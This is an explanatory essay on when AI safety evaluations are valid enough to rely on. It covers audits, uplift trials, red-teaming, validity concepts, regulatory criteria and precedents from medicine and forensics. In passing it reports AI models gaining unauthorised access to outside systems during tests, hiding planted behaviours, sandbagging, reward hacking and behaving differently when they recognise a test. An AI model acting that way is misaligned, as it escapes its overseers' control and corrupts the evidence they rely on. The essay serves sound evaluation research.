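# When are AI safety evaluations ready to rely on? Validation and overclaiming

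## What is a safety evaluation, and what would make one ready to rely on?

A safety evaluation is a test or investigation meant to give evidence about harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) model could cause or allow. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write code. Many now also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies that build the models, called developers, run most of the tests. Outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, run others or check the developers' claims. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the tests and the developer's conclusions.

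Safety evaluation results help determine whether and when a model is released, and with what restrictions. Whether the tests are reliable enough for these decisions is a separate question from whether a given model is dangerous, because a harmless model can pass a worthless test.

### Five kinds of evaluation

A question set is an exam with fixed questions and an answer key. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone plan an attack, and the score is the share the model gets right. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in a guide to such tests that a right answer doesn't show how easily a person could have found the same information online, and that a model may have seen the questions in training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports an observation by the researcher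 Righetti that a model which does badly on a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one which does well on biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

Agent tasks give the model a goal and some tools instead of a question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a test in which the model had to plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a variant with reduced safety training, which makes sense because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have done the task. The variant did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1.

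A human uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with and without the model. CSET cites a 2024 RAND Corporation trial on planning biological attacks, in which differences in the participants' own expertise mattered more than access to a language model. Anthropic used a looser version of this design in its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. They were guessing, because they had not done the task without it, and results from a group working without the model would be better evidence.

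In red-teaming, testers try to break a safeguard. They often use misleading instructions or role-play to get the model to violate its restrictions, but they can also attack the systems around the model. For example, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

The last type is the alignment audit, an open-ended investigation of a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Anthropic automates much of this work. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the procedure, one AI model (the investigator) tests another (the target) in simulated situations. The investigator can write the target's instructions, invent user messages and tool results, and rewind a conversation to try a different approach. A second AI model then scores the target's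 behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions, such as honesty. Each audit consists of 2,300 sessions that start from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios.

Question sets, agent tasks and uplift trials are usually capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when pushed to do its best. An audit is mostly a propensity evaluation, which tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice.

### Score, claim and decision

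People routinely confuse the score a test produces, the claim someone draws from the score, and the decision someone bases on the claim. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, use a mathematical example to distinguish the score from the claim. A system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person concludes that it can also do linear algebra from a textbook, another that it reasons like a human expert. The second conclusion goes much further beyond the score, because human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems barely test. They argue that the further a claim goes beyond what the testers measured, the greater the burden of proof. Even the first conclusion is an inference. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, object to the habit of presenting benchmark scores as direct measurements of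 ability, since any such reading already assumes a theory of what it means to be able to do the task.

The biological tests of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, show all three pieces in a safety setting. Opus 5 scored about level with Claude Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly higher on some of them. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 claims, based on evidence beyond the automated scores, that it is the weaker of the two in this field and falls short of the threshold for helping to develop novel weapons. Anthropic decided to release Opus 5 with the same protections as its predecessor. Someone who had seen only the automated scores could reasonably have made a different claim.

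The two main kinds of safety claim, that a model cannot do X and that it will not do X, need different support. A low score shows that the model cannot do X only if the testers brought out its full ability through prompting, tools and training, which is called elicitation. The claim that the model will not do X can be true however capable the model is, but it requires that the model behaved in the test as it would elsewhere, which is harder to establish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts its evidence into means, which corresponds to the first claim, motive, which corresponds to the second, and opportunity, which covers a further claim that the safeguards in place would make an attempt fail.

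The wording of a claim also affects what evidence it needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a serious trick for getting past the model's safeguards. This is a statement about the results of a search. To claim that Fable 5.1 has no critical jailbreak, the company would also need evidence about how good the search was.

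Validation is the work of gathering that sort of evidence to establish whether a method's results support the claim drawn from them. The standard definition in educational and psychological testing, which Salaudeen and colleagues adopt, ties validity to "proposed uses of tests", so a test can only be valid for a particular use. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief based on the same framework, asks what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. Developers seldom answer the last question explicitly. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) observes that system cards report observed behaviour alongside safety conclusions but rarely state the inference connecting them.

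Readiness means enough validation evidence for a stated use, so a method can be ready for one use and not for another. How much evidence is enough depends partly on what happens if the claim is wrong. Anthropic's lower biological threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic says it is hard to be confident whether a model crosses this threshold, and it treats Opus 5 as though it does. An imprecise test does limited damage here because the protections are on whatever the result. The imprecision would be much more serious if a low score were the reason for leaving the protections off.

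The step from claim to decision can also go wrong by itself. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 stays below the higher biological threshold, but complains that nobody has said what number would have put it above. Without a stated number, scores can keep rising modestly without anyone concluding that the model has crossed the threshold.

### The vocabulary of measurement, with a blood test

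Medicine has long faced the same problem, and its tests make the main terms easier to understand. The figures in this table are invented.

| Term | A blood test for an infection | A safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity: the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after | The test reacts to this infection and ignores other causes of inflammation | A "deception" score rises when the model deceives and stays put when it is merely mistaken |
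| Reliability: the degree to which repeating a test, or having others repeat it, gives the same result | Two laboratories get the same result from one sample | A second team runs the test and gets about the same score |
| External validity: the degree to which a result holds outside the test setting | A test that worked on hospital patients also works in a village clinic | A model that behaves well in simulated tasks behaves the same way with real users |
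| Detection rate: the share of models that have a given fault in which the method finds it | Of 100 infected people, 90 test positive: 90% | Of 50 models with a hidden fault, the method finds it in 20: 40% |
| False alarm rate: the share of models without the fault in which the method reports it | Of 100 uninfected people, 5 test positive: 5% | Of 50 models without the fault, the method reports it in 10: 20% |

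Reliability is the easiest of these to check, and people can easily mistake it for the others. A bathroom scale can give consistent readings that are all two kilos too high. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that using the same procedure on two systems does not by itself make a comparison of their red-teaming scores valid.

The two rates are harder to get, because they require cases where the truth is known independently. A doctor can grow the bacteria in a dish, but nobody has an equivalent for a fault that arose by accident in a commercial model. Researchers therefore make model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 of them. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and does not admit to it when asked. Researchers can then measure an auditing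 method's detection rate on these models. The rate varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to catch than models that had learned it from demonstrations. A detection rate therefore applies to a method used on a particular type of fault, and it is uncertain how closely planted faults resemble accidental ones.

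Unlike an infection, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and change its behaviour. This makes external validity harder to establish. The nearest medical parallel is probably blood pressure, which rises in some patients because a doctor is measuring it.

### One audit, two uses

Suppose a developer runs an alignment audit on a half-trained model to look for bugs, and the judge model flags a session in which the target model appears to have invented the result of a calculation. An engineer can check this by reading the transcript, so the finding needs little other proof. If the judge was wrong, the engineer has lost some time. If the audit missed other faults, the developer is no worse off than without it. Even an audit that catches only three in ten serious faults works well for this purpose, because it leads to three repairs that would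 not otherwise have happened. The developer only needs to validate that enough of the audit's alarms are real to justify reading them.

Suppose that after training, the audit finds no faults and the developer cites this as grounds for release. The procedure is the same as before, but the developer is now relying on an absence of findings, which nobody can confirm by reading a transcript. At the same detection rate, a model with one serious fault has a seven in ten chance of passing. To rely on the result, the developer would have to know that rate for the most damaging faults, including kinds that nobody has thought to plant in a model organism. The simulated scenarios would also have to resemble what the model will meet in use, and the model would have to have behaved well for reasons other than recognizing the test. If the developer has already used the audit for debugging and fixed everything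 the audit could find, it should expect a clean result from the same audit, whatever other faults remain.

Anthropic uses its audit in something like this second way, alongside other evidence. The card for Opus 5 calls the model Anthropic's most aligned to date on the automated audit, and assesses the overall risk from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, as "very low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the reasoning. It claims that severe misalignment which pervades a model's behaviour and has escaped notice is "very unlikely". The alignment assessment, which includes the audit, is one of four grounds for this claim, and by itself it supports only "unlikely". The others are experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, and an examination of how the company trained the models in question.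 Combining the four to reach "very unlikely" is reasonable if they are at least partly independent, but the other three add little if they all share a blind spot. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

Later events suggest how demanding the second use was. On July 30, six days after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low" and gave those disclosures as the reason. That evidence came from a scan of roughly 141,000 old test transcripts. Anthropic later explained that the scan had missed a set in which staff found a fourth incident in August. Finding the first three was still valuable,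 but a statement that there were only three would have been false.

Timing can also make a method fit for one use and unfit for another. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is a third-party evaluator that stands to benefit from deeper access, but the reasoning holds regardless. A test run just before release may be good evidence about what customers will get, but it comes too late to prevent harm at the developer during training.

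### Why the question matters now

Companies and governments already rely on these methods. In late September 2026, six large AI companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026), both outside evaluators and AI companies said that evaluation science is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems behave as people intend. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss of control over AI, said it is very difficult to make results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Evaluators can also have too little time. SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five business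 days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

The tests are still useful. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another evaluator, told NPR that the test results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models, and Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to serve a long-term goal. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reasonably argues that current tests of AI agents give "directional signal", but that weak validity, a scientific flaw in academic comparisons, is a failure of governance when the tests are used for deployment decisions and safety certificates.

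In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as embedded assessors, but told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Several researchers thought the access was too narrow. One of the projects will check the evaluations themselves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will examine how well the internal alignment tests OpenAI already runs capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

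## By what criteria can a method be judged ready?

Several public bodies and research groups have recently published criteria for AI evaluations. They mostly agree that a good test measures the right thing, resembles real conditions, and gives the same result when someone else runs it. They say much less about how well a test must meet these criteria before people can rely on its results.

### Four criteria that came out of a legal question

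The most useful list of criteria for risk evaluations comes from *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., *Science*, 2026). Some of its authors work at the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and the others are outside researchers and evaluators. They wrote in a personal capacity, after workshops the AI Office held on when a regulator may legally require a company to run a particular evaluation.

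EU law requires regulators to act proportionately. A measure has to be suitable (effective enough for a legitimate aim), necessary (no less restrictive measure would work as well), and balanced (its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit). Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria for deciding whether an evaluation is suitable.

A realistic evaluation reflects real-world conditions. A hacker works with noisy inputs and incomplete information, so a test in which the model must search a whole codebase is more realistic than one in which it receives a tidy excerpt of code.

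A sensitive evaluation can detect meaningful changes in a model's performance. If every recent model scores 98%, or every model scores zero, the test can't show that the newest one is more dangerous than the last. The EvalEval Coalition (2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 text benchmarks it examined from developers' technical reports, meaning the best models score close to the ceiling and their scores are statistically indistinguishable.

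An evaluation is specific if it is tied closely enough to the risk in question, for example because it tests a step that an attacker would have to carry out. A general programming exam is only loosely tied to cyberattacks.

A rigorous evaluation follows measurement science, which includes validity, reliability and technical standards. Rigor is the last criterion and covers most of the terms in the blood-test table, so anyone who checks it off without doing a great deal of work hasn't met it.

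"Sensitivity" and "specificity" have different meanings in medicine, where sensitivity is the share of sick people a test detects and specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. An evaluation can be sensitive and specific in Mougan's sense even if nobody knows either figure. For example, it might track small improvements in hacking skill and closely follow a plausible attack scenario, even though nobody has checked how often it misses a model that could carry out the attack.

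The criteria are matters of degree. Mougan and colleagues leave the required degree to case-by-case judgement, with input from scientists, and they describe the minimum amount of information an evaluation must provide as an open research problem. Their criteria therefore help an evaluator find weaknesses in a method but don't settle when it is ready. They were also written for a question with a lower bar, which is whether a test is worth requiring. A cheap test that catches only some faults, like the audit that catches three in ten, can be worth requiring even though passing it is a poor reason to release a model.

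### Necessity and burden

Once an evaluation is suitable, the regulator has to compare its burden with that of the alternatives. The burden consists of intrusiveness, such as access to sensitive parts of the model or interruptions to a service in use, and resources, including the staff, time and computing power needed to build and run the test.

Evaluation methods can be plotted on a graph with burden on the horizontal axis and effectiveness on the vertical axis. Each method is a curve, because testers can run it with more tasks, better tools or longer time limits, and each configuration is a point on that curve. At a given level of effectiveness, only the least burdensome point counts as necessary in the legal sense. The regulator then chooses among the remaining points, balancing effectiveness against burden.

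That choice should depend on how likely and severe the model's harm is estimated to be, how confident anyone is in that estimate, how large the company is, and whether it caused its own constraints. The last factor presumably applies to a developer that sets its own launch date and leaves only four days for outside testing. Mougan and colleagues add that the precautionary principle, which also binds EU authorities, weighs considerably in favor of continuing the tests until the evaluators are confident enough in their risk estimate.

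All this is reasonable as law, but a test's burden doesn't affect whether its result is believable. If the better test is too expensive and the regulator settles for a weaker one, the decision may be proportionate, but that doesn't make the weaker test more accurate, so people have to claim less based on its result.

### Three tests of hacking ability

Mougan and colleagues apply their criteria to a scenario in which a malicious person uses a model to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. They compare three existing methods, all of which have the model attempt such tasks repeatedly in a controlled environment.

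HonestCyberEval is the easiest and cheapest. It gives the model key information that a real attacker would not have, including the specific segments of code where the test's builders planted flaws. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions and has a wider range of tasks from across the attack process. This makes very high and very low scores less likely, but testers have to set up and coordinate several systems. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of vulnerabilities and requires the model to both discover and exploit them. The number of tasks also makes its results statistically more reliable, but it appears to be the most expensive.

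The authors conclude that each method is necessary at some level of effectiveness. If the regulator needs only a rough answer, HonestCyberEval provides it with the least burden. If the regulator needs a precise answer, only CyberGym provides it. The comparison uses no measured values for effectiveness or burden, so it illustrates the reasoning but doesn't establish how good the three methods are.

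They apply the four criteria leniently. They think it is arguably enough that a method is sufficiently specific and realistic, and that no preliminary evidence suggests a lack of sensitivity or rigour. A new test that nobody has examined would therefore pass two of the four criteria. This is defensible for deciding whether to require a test, and they present the case as a simplified example. But relying on a clean result should require evidence that the method is sensitive and rigorous.

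Mougan and colleagues regard HonestCyberEval, the easy test in the example, as a screening tool. A model's inability to do the task is informative and reassuring, while success is only a weak sign of risk. Righetti's observation about biology questions follows the same reasoning.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 models could carry out the real attack. On the easy test, 19 of those 20 succeed, and 40 of the other 80 also succeed because of the hints.

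- 41 models fail, and only one of them is dangerous. Failure lowers the probability of danger from 20% to about 2%.
- 59 models succeed, and 19 of them are dangerous. Success raises the probability from 20% to about 32%.

The reassurance depends almost entirely on the assumption that 19 of the 20 dangerous models succeed. If half of them instead fail, because they refuse the task, the testers prompted them badly, or they deliberately underperform, then 50 models fail and 10 of those are dangerous. That is 20%, the same as before the test, so failure is no longer evidence that a model is safe.

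Evaluators can check for some of this by reading the transcripts for refusals and by testing a variant with less safety training, as Anthropic did for the influence campaign. They also need a reason to think the easy task is a component of the hard one. A model that fails on an artificial flaw might do better with a natural one. Even a convincing failure is evidence only about this type of attack, because all three methods leave out others, such as breaking encryption.

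A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and move on to BountyBench or CyberGym if there are signs of higher risk. The French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security gives similar advice for evaluators with limited resources, according to a summary by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. It recommends that evaluators first work out what decision the test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They can then start with light tests. This approach becomes less useful as models improve, because once every new model succeeds at the easy task, evaluators can't use it to decide which models can skip the expensive test and have to run that test every time.

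### What official guidance asks of evaluators

Two official documents turn such criteria into instructions. One is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, particularly Appendix 3 to its safety and security chapter. Companies can follow the Code to meet their duties under the AI Act. The other is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network's members are the EU and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan.

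Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is true within the test. A high score lacks internal validity if the model got it because someone had left the solution file in the test environment. Reproducibility is close to what the blood-test table calls reliability. The appendix also sets requirements for elicitation, so that testers don't report a low score simply because they didn't try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

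Mougan and colleagues say their four criteria are in line with the Code, which also requires that evaluations target specific risks described in scenarios and match the way people are expected to use the model. "Realistic" roughly corresponds to external validity, and "rigorous" to internal validity and reproducibility. But none of the Code's three headline terms corresponds to "sensitive". This matters because a saturated test, on which every model gets full marks, can still do well on reproducibility, since a second laboratory can easily reproduce the result.

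The Network's guide is much more detailed and is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. Before choosing a test, evaluators should write down why they are testing and define what they want to measure. They should then check what a candidate test is claimed to measure and whether the available evidence supports the claim, inspecting individual questions by hand where possible. They should work out whether the test measures the ability directly, is only related to it, or predicts a later outcome. If it is only related, they need evidence for the connection from threat models and subject experts. They should also consider whether the questions are too easy or too hard, how varied they are, whether there are enough, and whether the model may have seen them in training.

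Evaluators usually try many prompts and settings to elicit a model's best performance. If they report the score on the same questions they used for tuning, part of that score is luck. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using a handful of questions for first experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result.

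The split makes the final result less precise. On a test of 100 questions, it might leave 25 for that result. If the model gets about half of them right, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 70%. Using all 100 questions would narrow this to about 40–60%, but could inflate the score by an unknown amount. Neither option is attractive for a small set of specialist questions about weapons, and the solution is to write more questions.

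The guide also says evaluators should check an AI grader against human judgements on a representative sample. It warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they wanted to know. If a model mentions that it may be in a test, evaluators should report this, but they shouldn't assume that a model hasn't noticed just because it never mentions it.

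This advice is sensible, but its scope is narrow. The guide excludes agent evaluations, red-teaming, human uplift studies and propensity evaluations. Of the five kinds of evaluation in the previous section, it covers only question sets, which are the easiest to run and the furthest from real harm. The Network does say that many of its practices also apply to agent tests, and it refers readers to more specialised guidance. The guide also excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow every step and still draw a conclusion that the score doesn't support.

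### Good criteria can conflict

Testing the lists against each other also shows that no method can do well on everything at once.

One conflict is between secrecy and replication. The Network recommends keeping questions or answers private so that they don't end up in training data. But ISED, the Canadian government department for innovation, says in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should disclose enough for others to replicate the evaluation or its methods where feasible. UK AISI describes a compromise called selective disclosure, in which evaluators are open about a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive details, such as biological or cyber datasets. This protects the test, but outsiders can't check the questions, where many of the mistakes are. It would help if the evaluator gave the private material to a second group with no stake in the result.

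Another conflict is between comparing models fairly and eliciting the most each can do. If evaluators give two models the same prompt and it suits one better, the other's score is weak evidence of what that model can do. The Network recommends that evaluators always keep the grading the same, and decide how far to standardise the prompts according to their goal. They should adapt the prompt to the model if they want to know the most it could do, but hold everything except the prompt constant if they want to know which prompt works better on it.

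Realism can also reduce reproducibility. A test that lets an agent use live websites is more realistic than one with saved copies, but next month the websites will be different. That seems acceptable for an early warning, but probably not for a number that is supposed to have legal consequences.

The right choice in each case depends on how the method will be used, which is another reason not to combine the criteria into a general quality score.

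### What agreement among experts can add

If measurement science doesn't settle how good is good enough, experts might still be able to agree on an answer. The Evals-Consensus project has tried this with the Delphi method, in which participants typically rate proposals separately, see each other's answers, and then rate the proposals again. According to the AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the project works like a pre-registered protocol and takes input from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. It launched its first guidance in June 2026 after a public consultation, along with a statement signed by individuals and organisations around the world. The AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting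 evaluations.

A literature review in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) was a starting point for a Delphi study on evaluation standards, apparently the same one. The reviewers acknowledge that their selection favours highly cited work and may under-represent newer or marginal views. They also relied on subjective judgement throughout, but assigned two people to each step to limit bias.

Broad agreement that a practice is good isn't evidence that it catches dangerous models. Experts who all rely on the same untested assumption will agree even if it is wrong. Some participants also come from companies whose products are being evaluated, so they have a stake in how demanding the standard becomes. Agreement is still useful for other purposes. If evaluators document their tests in the same way, others can compare the results and spot what is missing. Agreement also gives a regulator some protection against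 the charge that it invented its requirements.

Pre-registration, where evaluators commit to a plan before seeing the results, does more to prevent overclaiming. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a step-by-step protocol that requires it, starts from the observation that AI evaluation has no established protocol. The Network also treats pre-registration as best practice, and recommends that evaluators review and approve the planned experiments and a draft of the report before they start work with the model. The plan can include the score at which evaluators would conclude that the model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz complained that nobody had named such a score for Mythos 5.2. Naming one in advance stops people from moving the threshold after they see the result, though it doesn't make the test more accurate.

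### Why a single readiness scale fits poorly

Engineers can describe how mature a technology is with NASA's technology readiness levels, which run from 1, where the basic principles have been observed, to 9, where the system has been proven in operation. One could rate safety evaluations the same way and say, for example, that alignment audits are at level 5.

The scale already has trouble with ordinary AI products. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) reviews the problems and the attempts to fix them. NASA developed the levels for hardware and software that behave predictably, whereas an AI system depends on its data and can get worse when conditions change. Lavin and colleagues therefore designed a version for machine learning, with levels from 0 to 9 that run from basic research, through tests on noisy real-world data, to monitoring after deployment. At each level, people from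 different disciplines review the project before it can move up, and a standard card records its state. A project can also go back to an earlier level (a "switchback").

This is an improvement, but readiness scales mostly track the environment in which a technology has worked. Long use is decent evidence for a product such as a translation system, because users notice and complain when it fails. A failed alignment audit usually produces a clean report, so nobody notices. A developer could run the same audit on every model for years, and it would count as proven in operation while its detection rate remained unknown. Even ordinary AI systems can rate very differently once risks are considered. Vasquez and colleagues cite national security work by Browne and colleagues in which commercially mature systems, at level 9 on the classic scale, scored as low as 1 on a scale that included AI-specific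 risks.

A technology can also be very mature for a narrow task while its general form is still basic research, as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found when they adapted the scale to AI for the European Commission. Vasquez and colleagues address this by grading each system on the scope its makers claim for it. If the evidence covers less than the claim, the level usually falls. In auditing, the claim "this method finds secret loyalties that models learned from synthetic documents" could earn a fairly high level, and "this method finds misalignment" a low one. The method is the same in both cases, so a level for the method means little without the claim.

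Some parts of the readiness approach are still worth keeping. One is the rule, which Vasquez and colleagues take from earlier frameworks, that a system is only as ready as its least ready essential part. An automated audit with excellent scenarios is therefore not ready if nobody has checked its judge model against human readers. Switchbacks are also worth keeping, because evidence that was sound for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

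However, one of their rules would be dangerous for safety evaluations. When a project's description doesn't mention some aspect of readiness, such as the legality of its data, they treat the omission as neutral. This is fair for their automatic classifier, which works from a written description alone and which they tried out on graduate theses. But if a safety evaluation's description omits the detection rate, that should count against the method, because people need the rate to interpret a clean result.

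### How three older fields approve a test

Other fields have had decades to work out when a test is good enough to act on, and their procedures are more substantial than a scale.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can qualify a biomarker, which is a measurable sign of a bodily process or disease, for use in developing drugs. Each qualification comes with a "context of use", a short statement of what the biomarker is and what people may use it for. For example, the FDA has qualified total kidney volume for choosing participants in trials on polycystic kidney disease. Combined with a patient's age and kidney function, it helps identify people whose disease is likely to progress. A company that wants to use shrinking kidneys as proof that its drug works has to justify that use separately. The FDA also expects more evidence when a wrong decision would cause more harm.

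This is the closest existing precedent for readiness as the term is used here. An audit would need separate evidence for each context of use, such as finding bugs in a half-trained model or showing that a finished model has no serious fault. The analogy is limited because new versions of AI models come out every few months, whereas human kidneys stay the same.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a similar system for tests of whether chemicals are hazardous, including tests that replace animal experiments. Its Guidance Document 34, from 2005, defines validation as establishing a method's relevance and reliability for a defined purpose. A method is reliable if the same protocol gives reproducible results over time, both within and between laboratories. It is relevant if it is meaningful and useful for its purpose, which includes how accurately it predicts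 the effect people care about. In a typical validation study, several laboratories test the same chemicals, with coded labels so that they can't tell which ones are known to be harmful.

An AI version would be fairly straightforward to design. Several evaluators would test the same set of models and report any faults they found, without being told which models had planted faults and which had none. *AuditBench* already supplies suitable models with planted faults. Comparing the reports would show how often each evaluator catches a fault, how often it raises a false alarm, and whether the evaluators agree. The weak point is the reference set, because AI researchers mostly have faults they made themselves, whereas toxicologists can use chemicals whose effects are known from harm they have already caused.

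The strictest standard comes from forensic science. In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed methods that courts had accepted for decades, such as matching fingerprints, bullets and bite marks. It said that a method has "foundational validity" only if empirical studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with measured error rates appropriate for the intended use. It considered separately whether an examiner had applied the method properly in a particular case.

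Fingerprint comparison was valid by this standard, but its false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. Firearms analysis fell short because it had only one properly designed study, and bite-mark analysis fell much further short. PCAST also stated that experience, professional judgement and certification programmes can't replace evidence of accuracy. The US Justice Department disputed the report, partly because it thought PCAST accepted too few kinds of study as evidence.

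Whatever the right answer is for forensics, PCAST's point about experience applies to AI evaluation. An examiner who wrongly matches a bullet and an auditor who misses a hidden fault both seldom find out, so neither learns from long practice how often they are wrong. When the stakes are high, then, neither a developer's years of experience with an audit nor a consensus among evaluators that the audit is good practice can replace measured error rates. One good study is better than none, but it shouldn't be enough for a decision that rests on the method alone.

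### Matching evidence to use

All three older systems approve methods for a stated purpose, and they suggest what to add as the purpose becomes more demanding. The table below combines the criteria in this section. It is not a published standard, and others could reasonably place some of the boundaries elsewhere.

The acceptable detection rate depends on how much damage a missed fault could do, how common such faults are, and what other protections are in place. Whoever makes the decision should choose the rate before the test and defend it publicly.

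The standard a method must meet rises most when it goes from being one line of evidence to being the sole ground for release, because nothing else will then catch what it misses. A legal certificate requires a still higher standard, even for the same model and test, because people who never saw the evidence will rely on the certificate, possibly long after the developer has changed the model.

| Use | What people conclude from the result | Minimum evidence |
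|---|---|---|
| Exploration: looking for faults to fix | This finding deserves a closer look | Someone can check each finding directly, for example in a transcript. Enough of the alarms are real to justify the time. A clean result counts for nothing. |
| Screening: deciding which models need heavier tests | A model that can't do the easy task doesn't need the harder test yet | Models known to have the dangerous ability almost always succeed at the easy task. Testers elicited the model's full ability and checked for refusals and deliberate underperformance. |
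| One line of evidence among several | The result makes the safety claim somewhat more or less likely | The test has a reasoned link to a stated risk. Repeated runs agree. Researchers have at least rough detection and false alarm rates from known cases. The developer states which blind spots the method shares with the other evidence. |
| Sole ground for release | A clean result means that the model is safe enough for this use | At least two independent groups have measured the detection rate for the most damaging faults, without knowing which models had them. There is evidence that results hold in real use and that the model didn't behave well merely because it recognised the test. The developer set the pass mark in advance. |
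| Legal certificate | People who can't see the evidence may rely on the result | All the evidence required of a sole ground for release. In addition, different qualified evaluators reach the same verdict with a fixed procedure. The certificate names the model version and the permitted use, and it lapses on a set date or when the model changes significantly. |

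## Does the test measure what its name says, and does it do so repeatably?

A pass mark that a developer sets in advance is only as good as the score it applies to. If a "harmlessness" score mostly reflects how well a model follows instructions, the test lacks construct validity, and a model can pass by getting better at following instructions. A test is unreliable if rewording its questions moves the score by several points, because the same model can then pass with one wording and fail with another. Construct validity is the more basic problem, because making a test more repeatable doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing.

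### One claim and five kinds of validity

Salaudeen and colleagues borrow five kinds of validity from psychology. One test they mention counts a model's harmful replies to high-stakes medical questions. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to five of 100 such questions, and the developer claims the model is safe enough to advise patients.

Content validity is how well a test's questions cover the subject it is meant to measure. If the questions in a medical advice test are all about drug doses, and none comes from someone who is having a stroke and doesn't know it, the score is weak evidence of how well a model gives medical advice in general. Experts usually judge coverage by matching the questions to the parts of the field, and red-teamers can look for missing cases.

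Criterion validity is how well a test's results agree with something people already trust. The developer could ask doctors to review advice from several models and check whether the models the doctors consider dangerous also do badly on the test (concurrent validity). It could also check whether models with better scores go on to harm fewer patients (predictive validity). The second check is more convincing, but it requires several models with different scores, as well as records of what happened after their release.

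Construct validity matters because "safe" is an abstract property that nobody can observe directly. Salaudeen and colleagues divide it into three parts:

- Structural validity: the questions group together as the theory predicts. If safe advice requires both medical knowledge and a sense of when to send someone to hospital, the results should show two clusters.
- Convergent validity: the score rises and falls with other measures of safe medical advice.
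- Discriminant validity: the score doesn't simply follow some other property. A model that refuses every medical question gives no harmful replies and gets a perfect score, so this test could easily be measuring refusal.

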